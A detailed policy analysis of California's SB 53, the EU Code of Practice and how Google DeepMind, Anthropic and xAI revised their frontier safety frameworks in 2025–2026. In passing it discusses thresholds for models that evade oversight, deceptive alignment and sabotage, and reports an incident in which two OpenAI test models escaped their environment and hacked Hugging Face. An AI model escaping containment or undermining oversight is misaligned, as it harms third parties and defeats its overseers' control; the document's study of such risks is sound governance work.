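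The law also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The exemption covers only statements, so a company that breaks its framework through an honest mistake is still in violation, though the Attorney General or a court might treat the violation as less severe.

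When a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it has to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, which should give outsiders some idea of how the model compared with the thresholds. But the company can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and a pass mark on a weapons test could plausibly qualify. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. The company must also send summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Those summaries stay confidential.

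### Why California chose disclosure

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stricter 2024 bill, SB 1047. That bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to use a third-party auditor. Penalties for some harms would have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for repeat offences. Newsom objected that the bill applied stringent standards even to the basic functions of large systems and lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

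Newsom then sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which based its principles on "trust but verify". A passage quoted in Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* notes that many firms had published thresholds that would trigger safety measures, but the report also found "systemic opacity in key areas". In July, Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 around the group's recommendations, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

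The argument for requiring disclosure is based on how little anyone knew. Lawmakers who act early may require measures that don't work, but waiting may mean acting too late. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain that SB 53 relies on companies' technical expertise to manage the risks and makes them disclose evidence that can inform later policy. To set a biological threshold in law, the legislature would have had to choose an actor, a baseline and a test, and developers had not agreed on any of these. A bad choice would have bound every company at once, and correcting it would have required another act.

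An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The September amendments removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The committee said these changes were meant to address opponents' concerns, and Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law. The Senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

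Without audits, the "verify" half of the principle depends mainly on incident reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General. The law protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report that their company has violated the act, which would include ignoring its own threshold. The same amendments removed that protection for contractors, so it would not cover an outside tester who reported that a company had disregarded a result. The working group's three leaders gave the act measured praise, saying in the Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that it "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

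### What a binding threshold does to its author

A company that can be fined might prefer a vague threshold because a breach is harder to prove. Under one hypothetical cyber threshold, the company can't release a model that succeeds in 60 of 100 simulated attacks until outside testers have failed to get past its safeguards. The Attorney General could prove a breach with a test record and a release date. Under a vaguer threshold, the company applies proportionate safeguards if it judges that a model materially raises cyber risk. The state would then have to show that the company reached that judgement and ignored it, or persuade a court that the safeguards were out of proportion. In their letter to the committee, business groups objected that the bill could impose a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to put violations right.

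A company could also keep its precise thresholds but put them in a voluntary policy, separate from a short compliance framework published for California. It could then revise or break the detailed promises at less legal risk. Anthropic, for one, now has both kinds of document. But the separation may not fully protect a company. The act defines a frontier AI framework broadly, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, so the Attorney General could argue that a detailed voluntary policy is one. The ban on misleading statements could also apply if a company announced safeguards in its voluntary policy that it knew it was not using, but openly withdrawing a voluntary promise would not be misleading.

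Once a threshold is in the binding document, however, a developer has an incentive to keep it, even if it would rather drop it. Before 2026, a developer could delete a threshold without giving a reason. Now it has to obey the threshold until it changes the document, and it has to publish the new text with a justification that journalists, rivals and its own staff can read.

Which incentive is stronger probably depends on when the company writes the threshold. A company can make a new threshold vague without the public seeing a more precise draft that its lawyers rejected. Weakening a precise threshold that is already published is more awkward, because anyone can compare the two versions. However, the act took effect only on 1 January 2026, so California did not require companies to justify loosening their policies in the preceding three months. The penalties are so small that legal exposure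 alone may not influence a large company much in either direction. Embarrassment or the prospect of a public lawsuit may well matter more.

One commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a summary posted online, raised a similar worry about the ban on false statements, arguing that it rewards companies for saying less about catastrophic risk. Another participant replied that companies cannot stay silent, because they have to publish frameworks and assessments. That is a fair answer for thresholds, although companies can still say very little about them. It doesn't address interviews and blog posts, where silence is still the safest course.

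### Anthropic's case and the critics' case

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company would have preferred a federal law, but argued that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington acted. It favoured disclosure over the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and said SB 53 would formalize what it and several competitors already did. It mainly argued that, without a legal duty, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing pressure to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programs to keep up with rivals.

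Anthropic had an obvious interest here, since it already published a framework and the law would burden it less than a company that did not. The argument still holds for secrecy, because a common duty to publish stops a company from gaining an edge that way. But a company could still gain an edge by setting a weaker threshold, since it can publish lax rules and comply. Anthropic wanted the law to go further by requiring more detail about tests and safeguards and letting regulators update the rules.

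The advocacy group ARI, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, called the law a good first step but objected that it provides no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments and sets no minimum for what they must commit to. A company could in effect publish a statement that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. It could also quickly drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. ARI quoted the working group's view that "transparency alone is insufficient" and Newsom's remark that the law "does a little, not enough".

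ARI is right that the act contains no general duty to reduce a catastrophic risk once a company has found one. A company has that duty only if its own framework creates it, so what the framework requires once a threshold is reached matters at least as much as how the threshold is defined. The objection that companies can drop commitments is a little too strong, because they must publish a justification, but no official has to accept it.

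In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, the incident fell outside California's disclosure rules. SB 53 requires a report only for death, bodily injury, harm on a catastrophic scale or certain kinds of deception by a model. The following month OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. The change would have required developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents, but it would not have given California any say over where a company sets its thresholds.

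### The two regimes compared

A tier that satisfies the Code would usually satisfy California's threshold clause too, if it covers the same risk. But a vague threshold that the company's model has already passed could be enough for California and still fall short of the Code. SB 53 does, however, require companies to publish more about their tiers than the Code does. A company that used one document for both would have to publish tiers that meet the Code's stricter standard, apart from any redactions. If it wrote two, it might publish only the one with looser tiers.

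| | SB 53 | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk; the AI Act's own duties generally begin at 10^25 operations |
| Risk categories | CBRN weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and serious crimes, and evasion of control, each above a fixed level of harm | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation, plus other systemic risks the company identifies; no fixed level of harm |
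| Tiers | Thresholds that "may" have several tiers; no test of measurability | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, with at least one that the model has not reached |
| Publicity | Full framework on the company's website, with redactions; reasons for material changes within 30 days | Full framework to the AI Office; a public summary only where necessary |
| Sanction | Up to $1 million per violation, including breach of the company's own framework; only the Attorney General can sue | No penalties in the Code itself; the European Commission enforces the AI Act, with powers from August 2026 |

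## Google DeepMind's revisions, September 2025 to April 2026

MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reports that Google committed to every measure in the Code on 30 July 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Google to Sign EU AI Code, Warns of Competitiveness Risks* (2025) reports that Google also warned that parts of the Code could hinder AI development in Europe. On 22 September, Google published version 3.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework, which contains its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Version 3.1 followed on 17 April 2026. Google did not name the Code or SB 53 as a reason for any of the changes, so the evidence for regulatory influence is their timing and wording.

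| Change | Matching part of the Code | Reason Google gave |
|---|---|---|
| A CCL for harmful manipulation (3.0) | Tiers for each specified risk | To build on its own research into manipulation |
| Explicit rules for when a risk is acceptable (3.0) | Measures 4.1 and 4.2 | To describe its risk assessment in more detail |
| Safety reviews before large-scale internal use of models that reach its AI research CCLs (3.0) | Measure 4.2, which covers use as well as sale | Internal use can also pose risks |
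| A yearly assessment of the framework (3.0) | Measure 1.3 | None |
| Lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels (3.1) | Measure 4.1, in part | To spot less extreme risks sooner |
| Stronger security for models at the misuse CCLs (3.1) | Measure 6.1 | To guard against insiders and non-state actors |
| A section on governance (3.1) | Commitment 8 | None |

### What version 3.0 added

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), published in February, had critical capability levels (CCLs) for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and "deceptive alignment", in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) added a CCL for manipulation, which covers models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and so cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google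 called this CCL exploratory and did not list the contexts, but a model that reached it would need the same review before release as one that reached the cyber CCL.

As a signatory to the Code, Google needed a tier for harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind's announcement of the new version, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), instead presented the manipulation CCL as a way to put the company's research into practice. It credited the revision as a whole to work with outside experts, lessons from earlier versions and "evolving best practices".

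Version 3.0 also set out when Google considers a risk acceptable. Google accepts the level of severe risk from a model that has reached no CCL. It can release a model that has reached a misuse CCL after judging that safeguards have reduced the risk enough and that the model's weights are secure. The Code's Measure 4.2 calls for such a judgment before further development as well as before release. Google, however, requires adequate misuse safeguards only for external release, so it can keep developing the model if it considers the weights secure. In version 2.0, Google had said that it might pause further development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0 omitted that passage.

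Some of the new wording closely follows the Code. Samwald and colleagues require a safety margin that allows for safeguards being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". Google used the same three words in the same order when listing what staff could consider in assessing safeguards. It also promised an early review if it had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy had been "materially undermined", two phrases from Measure 1.3. Neither passage was in version 2.0. In their announcement, Flynn and colleagues described misaligned models as interfering with people's ability to "direct, modify or shut down" them, the verbs used in the Code's definition of loss of control.

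### Thresholds that became less specific

Although the Code asked for measurable tiers, Google removed the clearest numerical marks from its thresholds two months later.

| Threshold | Version 2.0 | Versions 3.0 and 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Significant help that substantially increases a low-resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties | Help to low- to medium-resourced actors that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
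| Cyber | Two levels: drastically cheaper attacks on poorly defended organisations, or high-impact attacks for a tenth of the resources or less | One level: enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research, first level | AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | AI progress substantially faster than historical rates |
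| AI research, second level | Full automation of AI research at a competitive cost | Full automation of any Google team that works on improving AI capabilities, at a roughly comparable cost |

The first AI research threshold also became narrower. In February it covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up progress, but from September it covered only one that "has been used" to do so. A model that could double the pace of research, but that Google had not yet used this way, would have reached the old threshold but not the new one. Such a model might still reach one of Google's alert thresholds, which serve as early warnings.

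The cyber threshold became stricter in one respect. Google had previously compared a model's help with high-impact attacks to the help available from 2024 AI tools, and counted only the difference. In version 3.0, it measured all misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI. A rival's release therefore can't raise the baseline, but Google may still consider whether other public models are equally capable and poorly protected when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a rival released such a model in June, Google could justify weaker safeguards in July than in May for a model at the same CCL.

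### How Tracked Capability Levels work

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for risks of significant harm that may arise before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL). There are two TCLs, for CBRN and for "stealth and situational awareness". Cyber and manipulation still have one CCL each and no TCL, though Google may add more. A TCL marks a risk that needs managing in its own right, whereas an alert threshold only warns that a model may soon reach a CCL.

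A model reaches the stealth TCL if it can discover and use details of its surroundings, and get past basic oversight, well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. This definition is almost word for word that of the first "instrumental reasoning" level from February 2025, which was then a CCL, but Google has changed how it responds when a model reaches it. Google had planned to monitor the written reasoning of models at that level when it used them in high-stakes settings. Version 3.0 made the level illustrative and attached no rule for accepting the risk. Under version 3.1, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, including from high-risk internal use, and add safeguards if it finds that risk unacceptable. Google also removed the second instrumental reasoning level, which covered models that could undermine control even while Google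 monitored their outputs.

The CBRN TCL had no predecessor. Its definition differs from the CCL's mainly in the size of the harm.

| | CBRN TCL | CBRN CCL |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | "low to medium resourced actors" | "low to medium resourced actors" |
| Help | "uplift in reference scenarios" | "uplift in reference scenarios" |
| Harm | "material risk of CBRN attacks that could result in significant but not severe harm" | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
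| Baseline | No generative AI | No generative AI |
| Before external release | Safeguards, an assessment of the remaining risk and internal approval | The same, plus a safety case |
| Security | Whatever Google judges adequate | Security Level 2+, or another level Google judges adequate |

A safety case is a written, assessable argument that safeguards have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. Security Level 2+ starts from the second level of a scale that RAND, a research organisation, developed for protecting model weights. It adds measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

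Suppose a model can coach a small, poorly funded group through making a gas that could kill 20 people, but can't help with anything deadlier. Google would probably conclude that the model had reached the TCL but not the CCL. Its staff would develop and test safeguards, perhaps user verification and better detection of attempts to bypass refusals. A governance body would have to accept the remaining risk before release. If the model could instead help the group make a pathogen that could kill tens of thousands, Google would presumably conclude that it had reached the CCL, and the staff would also have to write a safety case.

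But if the gas could kill 200 people, an outsider could not tell which level applied, because Google doesn't say where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. Under California's law, 200 deaths in one incident would be well above the minimum for a catastrophic risk. If Google reserves "severe" for thousands of deaths, version 3.0 had no CBRN threshold for this model, and the TCL has now added one.

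### Whether these are tiers in the Code's sense

For CBRN, Google now defines two levels by capability, and a model that has reached only the TCL still has the CCL above it. This satisfies the structural part of Measure 4.1. It is less certain that the levels are measurable, because Google tests models against them but publishes no pass mark or casualty figure for either. They count as measurable only if expert judgement is enough and a tier doesn't need a score.

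If a model reached the CCL for CBRN, cyber or manipulation, Google would have to write a higher level to meet the Code. Loss of control is less straightforward, because the levels above the stealth TCL concern a different capability, which is how far a model speeds up or automates AI research. Google can plausibly count the stealth TCL and the levels above it as tiers for one risk, since the Code's definition of loss of control includes both resistance to human control and AI that improves AI. But a model could become much better at evading oversight without getting any closer to the next level.

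Google may also move an alert threshold after testing if a model reaches it but Google judges that the model is still far from the CCL and that its risks are acceptable. Google would have to revise the framework to move the CCL itself.

### The independent review

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review written in a personal capacity by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), judged the new version a meaningful improvement. It called the TCLs good practice that other companies should consider, and welcomed the stronger security. Google had thanked GovAI for input on version 2.0 of the framework, and GovAI's Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of one of the Code's working groups, commented on drafts of the review.

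The reviewer objected that Google had not explained the difference between significant and severe CBRN harm, and found the stealth TCL vague even though it was "arguably the most important TCL to get right". The framework also gave little detail about when outside experts would be involved or what information they would receive.

The new governance section is three sentences long. Google describes a "well-established and comprehensive" structure, but the reviewer noted that the section does not specify who makes which decisions, who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. In February 2025 Google had named three internal councils that might approve its response to an alert, but it names none in version 3.1.

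### One public framework for two regimes

Google probably uses version 3.1 as its framework for California. The GovAI review found that Google, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, did not appear to have introduced a separate compliance framework, and tentatively welcomed this. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that a framework under the law has to cover governance, cybersecurity and catastrophic risk from internal use, among other topics. Version 3.1 addresses governance and cybersecurity, and assesses some high-risk internal uses. It does not use California's term "catastrophic risk" or its figures for deaths and damage, and has no section on how Google incorporates national and international standards.

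California also requires a published justification for material changes. Google has publicly explained the TCLs in little more than a sentence, in a note added to Flynn and colleagues' announcement on the day version 3.1 came out. Measure 1.3 of the Code calls for the reasons behind changes as well as a description of them, but the changelog mostly lists what changed.

The public document seems incomplete under the Code because it lacks the timeline estimates that Measure 1.1 requires. Google may have given the AI Office a fuller version, as the Code allows, so outsiders can't tell whether Google left the estimates out of the public text or never made them.

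### How much regulation explains

The timing of version 3.0 proves little by itself. Google has revised the framework every seven to nine months since May 2024, so an update was due in autumn 2025 anyway. Google also faced outside pressure other than regulation. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted that version 2.0 came out a week before the Paris AI summit, and companies had promised in Seoul to publish frameworks by that summit. In version 2.0, Google also said it might add risk domains.

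Still, the Code is the most likely reason Google chose manipulation. SB 53 does not cover manipulation, and industry practice is a weak explanation because OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework five months earlier. The shared phrases are better evidence, since two drafting teams are unlikely to have arrived at all of them by chance. Google could have suggested some of them itself, because model providers were among the more than 1,000 stakeholders who contributed to the Code, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). But the phrases do not appear in version 2.0, which makes it more likely that Google took them from the Code.

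The Code probably explains version 3.1's security changes and its new rules for the stealth TCL. Measure 6.1 requires companies to plan for insiders and non-state attackers, the two groups that Google names. The Code also requires working acceptance criteria for loss of control, which version 3.0 had expressly declined to give for its misalignment levels. The governance section fits both the Code and SB 53, though its promise to allocate responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" almost exactly repeats Commitment 8, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

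It is harder to tell why Google added the CBRN TCL. The Code requires a tier that the model has not reached, and adding a lower tier does not help meet that requirement. SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries gives Google a better regulatory reason to track smaller disasters, but Google's own explanation, that it wanted to catch less extreme risks sooner, is just as plausible.

In a smaller edit, version 3.1 removed "reliably" from Google's claim that its process would "reliably prevent" the deployment of models with unacceptable risks. This may reflect the fact that California could now fine Google for breaking its framework. However, Google also gave itself less room by deleting the "for example" that introduced the conditions for accepting a risk at a CCL in version 3.0, so the conditions now read as requirements. It did not change the September wording of any misuse or AI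 research CCL.

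## Anthropic's and xAI's compliance documents, December 2025 to summer 2026

SB 53 required large developers to have a public framework by 1 January 2026, when the law took effect. Google seems to have kept a single document for every purpose. Anthropic wrote a second document for regulators and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. xAI replaced its only framework with a new one, in which it declared compliance with the law.

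### Anthropic's second document

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail its plans for SB 53. The framework sets tiers of model capability for cyber offence, CBRN threats, and sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic said it would use the framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while its Responsible Scaling Policy would continue to describe what the company thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it.

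The two documents cover very different scales of harm. In its policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It leaves statutory definitions to separate compliance frameworks, including California's, which sets a much lower threshold. Anthropic wanted to keep the policy focused on the most severe risks rather than expand it to meet every legal duty.

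Those are reasonable grounds for having two documents. Keeping the documents separate also lets Anthropic revise its more ambitious promises at less legal risk. OpenAI adopted a similar pair five months later.

### Which tiers came from the policy

When Anthropic published the compliance framework, version 2.2 of its policy was in force, with two thresholds for CBRN weapons and two for AI research. The table compares these with the compliance framework's tiers and with the thresholds in version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026.

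| Risk | Policy 2.2, May 2025 | Compliance framework, to July 2026 | Policy 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | CBRN: help to people with basic technical backgrounds; a large boost to moderately resourced state programmes | CBRN, including a threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons | Chemical and biological only: non-novel weapons; novel weapons |
| AI research and loss of control | Full automation of entry-level AI research; dramatic acceleration of AI scaling | Sabotage and loss of control, with automated research as Tier 2 | Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings; automated research |
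| Cyber offence | No threshold | Tiers | No threshold |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | "Nascent" tiers, added in March 2026 | No threshold |

The cyber and manipulation tiers are new, since the policy has no thresholds for either. The manipulation tiers are the clearest sign of regulatory influence. The EU Code covers manipulation but SB 53 does not, and Anthropic did not list it among the framework's risks in December. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, reproduces the framework's changelog, which records the addition on 2 March 2026 and uses the Code's term "systemic risk". The framework, which Anthropic had introduced as its response to SB 53, therefore addressed the EU Code as well, five months before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Anthropic may have given the AI Office tiers for manipulation earlier, in a confidential text.

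The tier for automated research and the threshold for novel weapons closely follow the policy. Each has a counterpart there with nearly the same name, and Anthropic changed both after changing the policy.

The law probably did not prompt the idea of a sabotage tier, though the tier's origin is less obvious because the compliance framework addressed sabotage two months before the policy had a threshold for it. By the time Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it had already promised sabotage risk reports for all later models that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities.

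### The end of the unilateral pledge

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to meet a threshold's safeguards regardless of what its competitors did, and Anthropic could have had to withdraw a model if it failed. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this rule with two lists. The first contains the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what other companies do. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promised to stay in line with the recommendations when it could be confident that other relevant developers were doing the same.

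The two lists differ most on the most dangerous models. Version 2.2 required safeguards beyond ASL-3, the standard Anthropic already applied to its strongest models, for a model that could greatly help a state weapons programme. Under version 3.0, if a model helps create novel weapons, Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and extend them to more kinds of use. It also plans to identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and share proposals for early detection with policymakers.

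Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably defeat the safeguards or misuse stolen weights. This would probably require security at about the fourth level of RAND's scale. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation for non-novel weapons but does not say it expects to for novel ones, so it could follow its own plan fully and still fall short of what it recommends.

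Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* called the change a dramatic shift, and reported that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* had already argued that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest commitments, concerning ASL-4. Anthropic's page of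 past versions did not explicitly highlight that change, though a marked-up copy linked from the page discussed it.

Anthropic's argument is sound for the case it describes, in which a pause would only let a careless rival take the lead, but outsiders can't easily tell when that case applies. Under the old rule, they needed to know whether a model had reached a threshold and whether the safeguards were in place. Now they also need to know how much confidence Anthropic has, or should have, in its competitors' safeguards.

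Anthropic's own account of the old policy also counts against the change. The company considers the policy a past success as a "forcing function", a public requirement that pushed staff to finish difficult safety work. It wants its new Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals, to have the same effect, but says these goals are not hard commitments. The pressure may be weaker because it is much easier for a company to admit missing a goal than to withdraw a product.

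In exchange, outsiders gained regular Risk Reports, which Anthropic must now publish every three to six months to explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. It aims to have independent experts review the reports. In April, version 3.2 of its policy allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, to request such reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. Readers of version 3.0 had also asked for clearer language, and version 3.1 stated that Anthropic remained free to pause development whenever it thought fit. This didn't oblige the company to pause, and it would have had the same freedom without any policy.

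In December, Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". When it abandoned this pledge, it announced the change and gave its reasons. But the pledge was part of its voluntary policy, from which Anthropic can remove a promise as long as it does so openly.

### Old thresholds, new names and new triggers

Version 3.0 also dropped the threshold for automating entry-level research. Anthropic had found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached this threshold. For any model that did, version 2.2 required Anthropic to write a case identifying the risks of misalignment and explaining how it had reduced them.

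The new threshold, "High-stakes sabotage opportunities", leads to a similar analysis in the Risk Reports but has a different trigger. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. A model could meet this description without being able to replace a junior researcher, so in this respect the threshold may apply earlier than the old one.

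By July 2026, Anthropic had renamed this threshold "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" without changing its definition, the company's planned measures or its recommendations to the industry. No law required the new name, and Anthropic did not present it as a substantive change.

The threshold for automated research changed much more. In February, a model met Anthropic's threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Version 3.1, from April, set two alternative conditions. Either Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress had reached twice the pace Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions. For the second, it also had to be plausible that automation was largely responsible and that continuing the trend could lead to further acceleration.

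Anthropic described this as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy. Part of it is a clarification, since the new text specifies that AI progress has to double, not researchers' productivity. But it also replaced a fixed historical rate with the company's estimate of what the rate would otherwise have been. If progress was faster after 2024 for other reasons, such as larger data centres, doubling the new baseline is harder than doubling the old one.

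Version 3.4 raised the threshold again. Progress now has to be double both the expected pace and the fastest pace that Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without significant AI contributions. Further acceleration has to seem "likely", where before it only had to be possible.

In Anthropic's illustration, developers would normally triple computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient in a year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate would mean two years' gains in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Now suppose the fastest sustained pace in the past was twelvefold a year, so that doubling it would mean a gain of 12 × 12 = 144-fold. If automation then produced a 100-fold gain in one year, it would have reached the threshold by the second route under April's wording but not under July's.

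Anthropic also rewrote the threshold for novel weapons, in version 3.3 in May.

| Part of the trigger | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | For example, a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities |
| Help | Significant help to make or obtain the weapon and deploy it | Enough to replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps hundreds, from design to deployment |
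| Harm | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Baseline | None given | For example, access only to the best AI models of 2023 |

The July text defines every part of the threshold more precisely than the February text, but which version is stricter depends on what the next models are good at. A model that helped a team make a pathogen as deadly as COVID-19 would have fallen below the February threshold but could reach the July one. A model that halved a team's work on something far worse, but still left the team needing a top specialist, could have reached the February threshold but would miss the July one.

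The policy became less definite about evidence. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it could not yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations would determine whether a model had passed a threshold. It wanted developers to make a strong argument for safety instead, and conceded that developers could have very different ideas of a good argument. This also matters for the compliance framework, because the Code calls for measurable tiers and Anthropic keeps adjusting the framework's tiers to match the policy.

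### Whether the two documents moved apart

Each time Anthropic changed a threshold in the policy that also appeared in the compliance framework, it made a corresponding change there.

| Change to the policy | Corresponding change to the compliance framework | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, 24 February | Revised tiers in all four risk categories, 2 March | 6 days |
| New definition of automated research, 2 April | Revised tier for automated research, 8 June | 67 days |
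| New threshold for novel weapons, 26 May | Revised threshold for novel weapons, 8 June | 13 days |
| Harder test for automated research, 8 July | Revised tier for automated research, 24 July | 16 days |

The legally binding document therefore follows changes in the voluntary policy. The changelog in *Silent Revision* gives only one reason for the July revision, alignment with version 3.4 of the policy, so readers mostly have to look in another document for the justification. The June entry is a little more informative because it refers to tracking "the threat model of concern" more closely.

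Anthropic's policy and its compliance framework have diverged in the risks they cover. The policy, which is better known, now has thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research, while the framework also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber offence and manipulation, as Anthropic (2026) confirmed in July. Someone who read only the policy would wrongly conclude that Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

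In its announcement, Anthropic stated the purpose of each document but not which one takes precedence. In practice, the compliance framework prevails where it is stricter, because Anthropic risks a penalty in California for breaking it. Where the policy makes a stricter promise, the state probably can't enforce that promise directly.

This could have mattered during the 67-day gap. If a model had become able in May 2026 to replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, but had not yet sped up progress enough to reach the compliance framework's older tier, the policy would have called for the company's planned measures. These include logging all critical AI development work and publishing an externally reviewed Risk Report. The compliance framework might have required nothing new until June.

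The legal document is also harder to check for relabeling than the voluntary one. Anthropic's website has every numbered version of the voluntary policy, most with marked-up copies that show the edits. But *Silent Revision* found that versions 1, 1.1 and 1.2 of the compliance framework were no longer available on the portal that hosted version 2, and counted this among its patterns of disclosure. The changelog records which tiers Anthropic changed, but readers need the old wording to tell whether a tier became stricter or looser.

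### xAI from August to December 2025

xAI issued its Risk Management Framework on 20 August 2025, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) later set it beside the Code's requirements. Four months later, on 30 December, xAI replaced it with the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. It revised that document on 30 June 2026.

| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
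|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Malicious use; loss of control | Malicious use; loss of control | CBRN; offensive cyber; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| Limit on answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions | Less than 1 in 20 | Less than 1 in 20 | None |
| Limit on dishonesty in the MASK test | Less than 1 in 2 | Less than 1 in 2 | None |
| Capability tiers | None | None | Mentioned but not defined |

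In the December text, xAI (2025) declares compliance with SB 53 and copies the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The framework also covers subjects that the law requires, such as national and international standards and the review of catastrophic risks before extensive internal use. But the two risk categories and both numerical limits are the same as in August. One sentence, about a test in which models look for mistakes in laboratory procedures, has a stray footnote and page number in the middle, presumably because someone pasted it from an older file.

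xAI would deploy a system only if it met two numerical limits. It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in an internal biology and chemistry test, which xAI had developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its rate of dishonesty also had to be below half on MASK, which compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

Neither limit is a capability threshold. The first measures how often a model refuses to help, not how much help it could give. A model with expert knowledge of virology would pass if it answered 4% of the restricted questions, even though a much weaker model would fail if it answered 10% of them badly.

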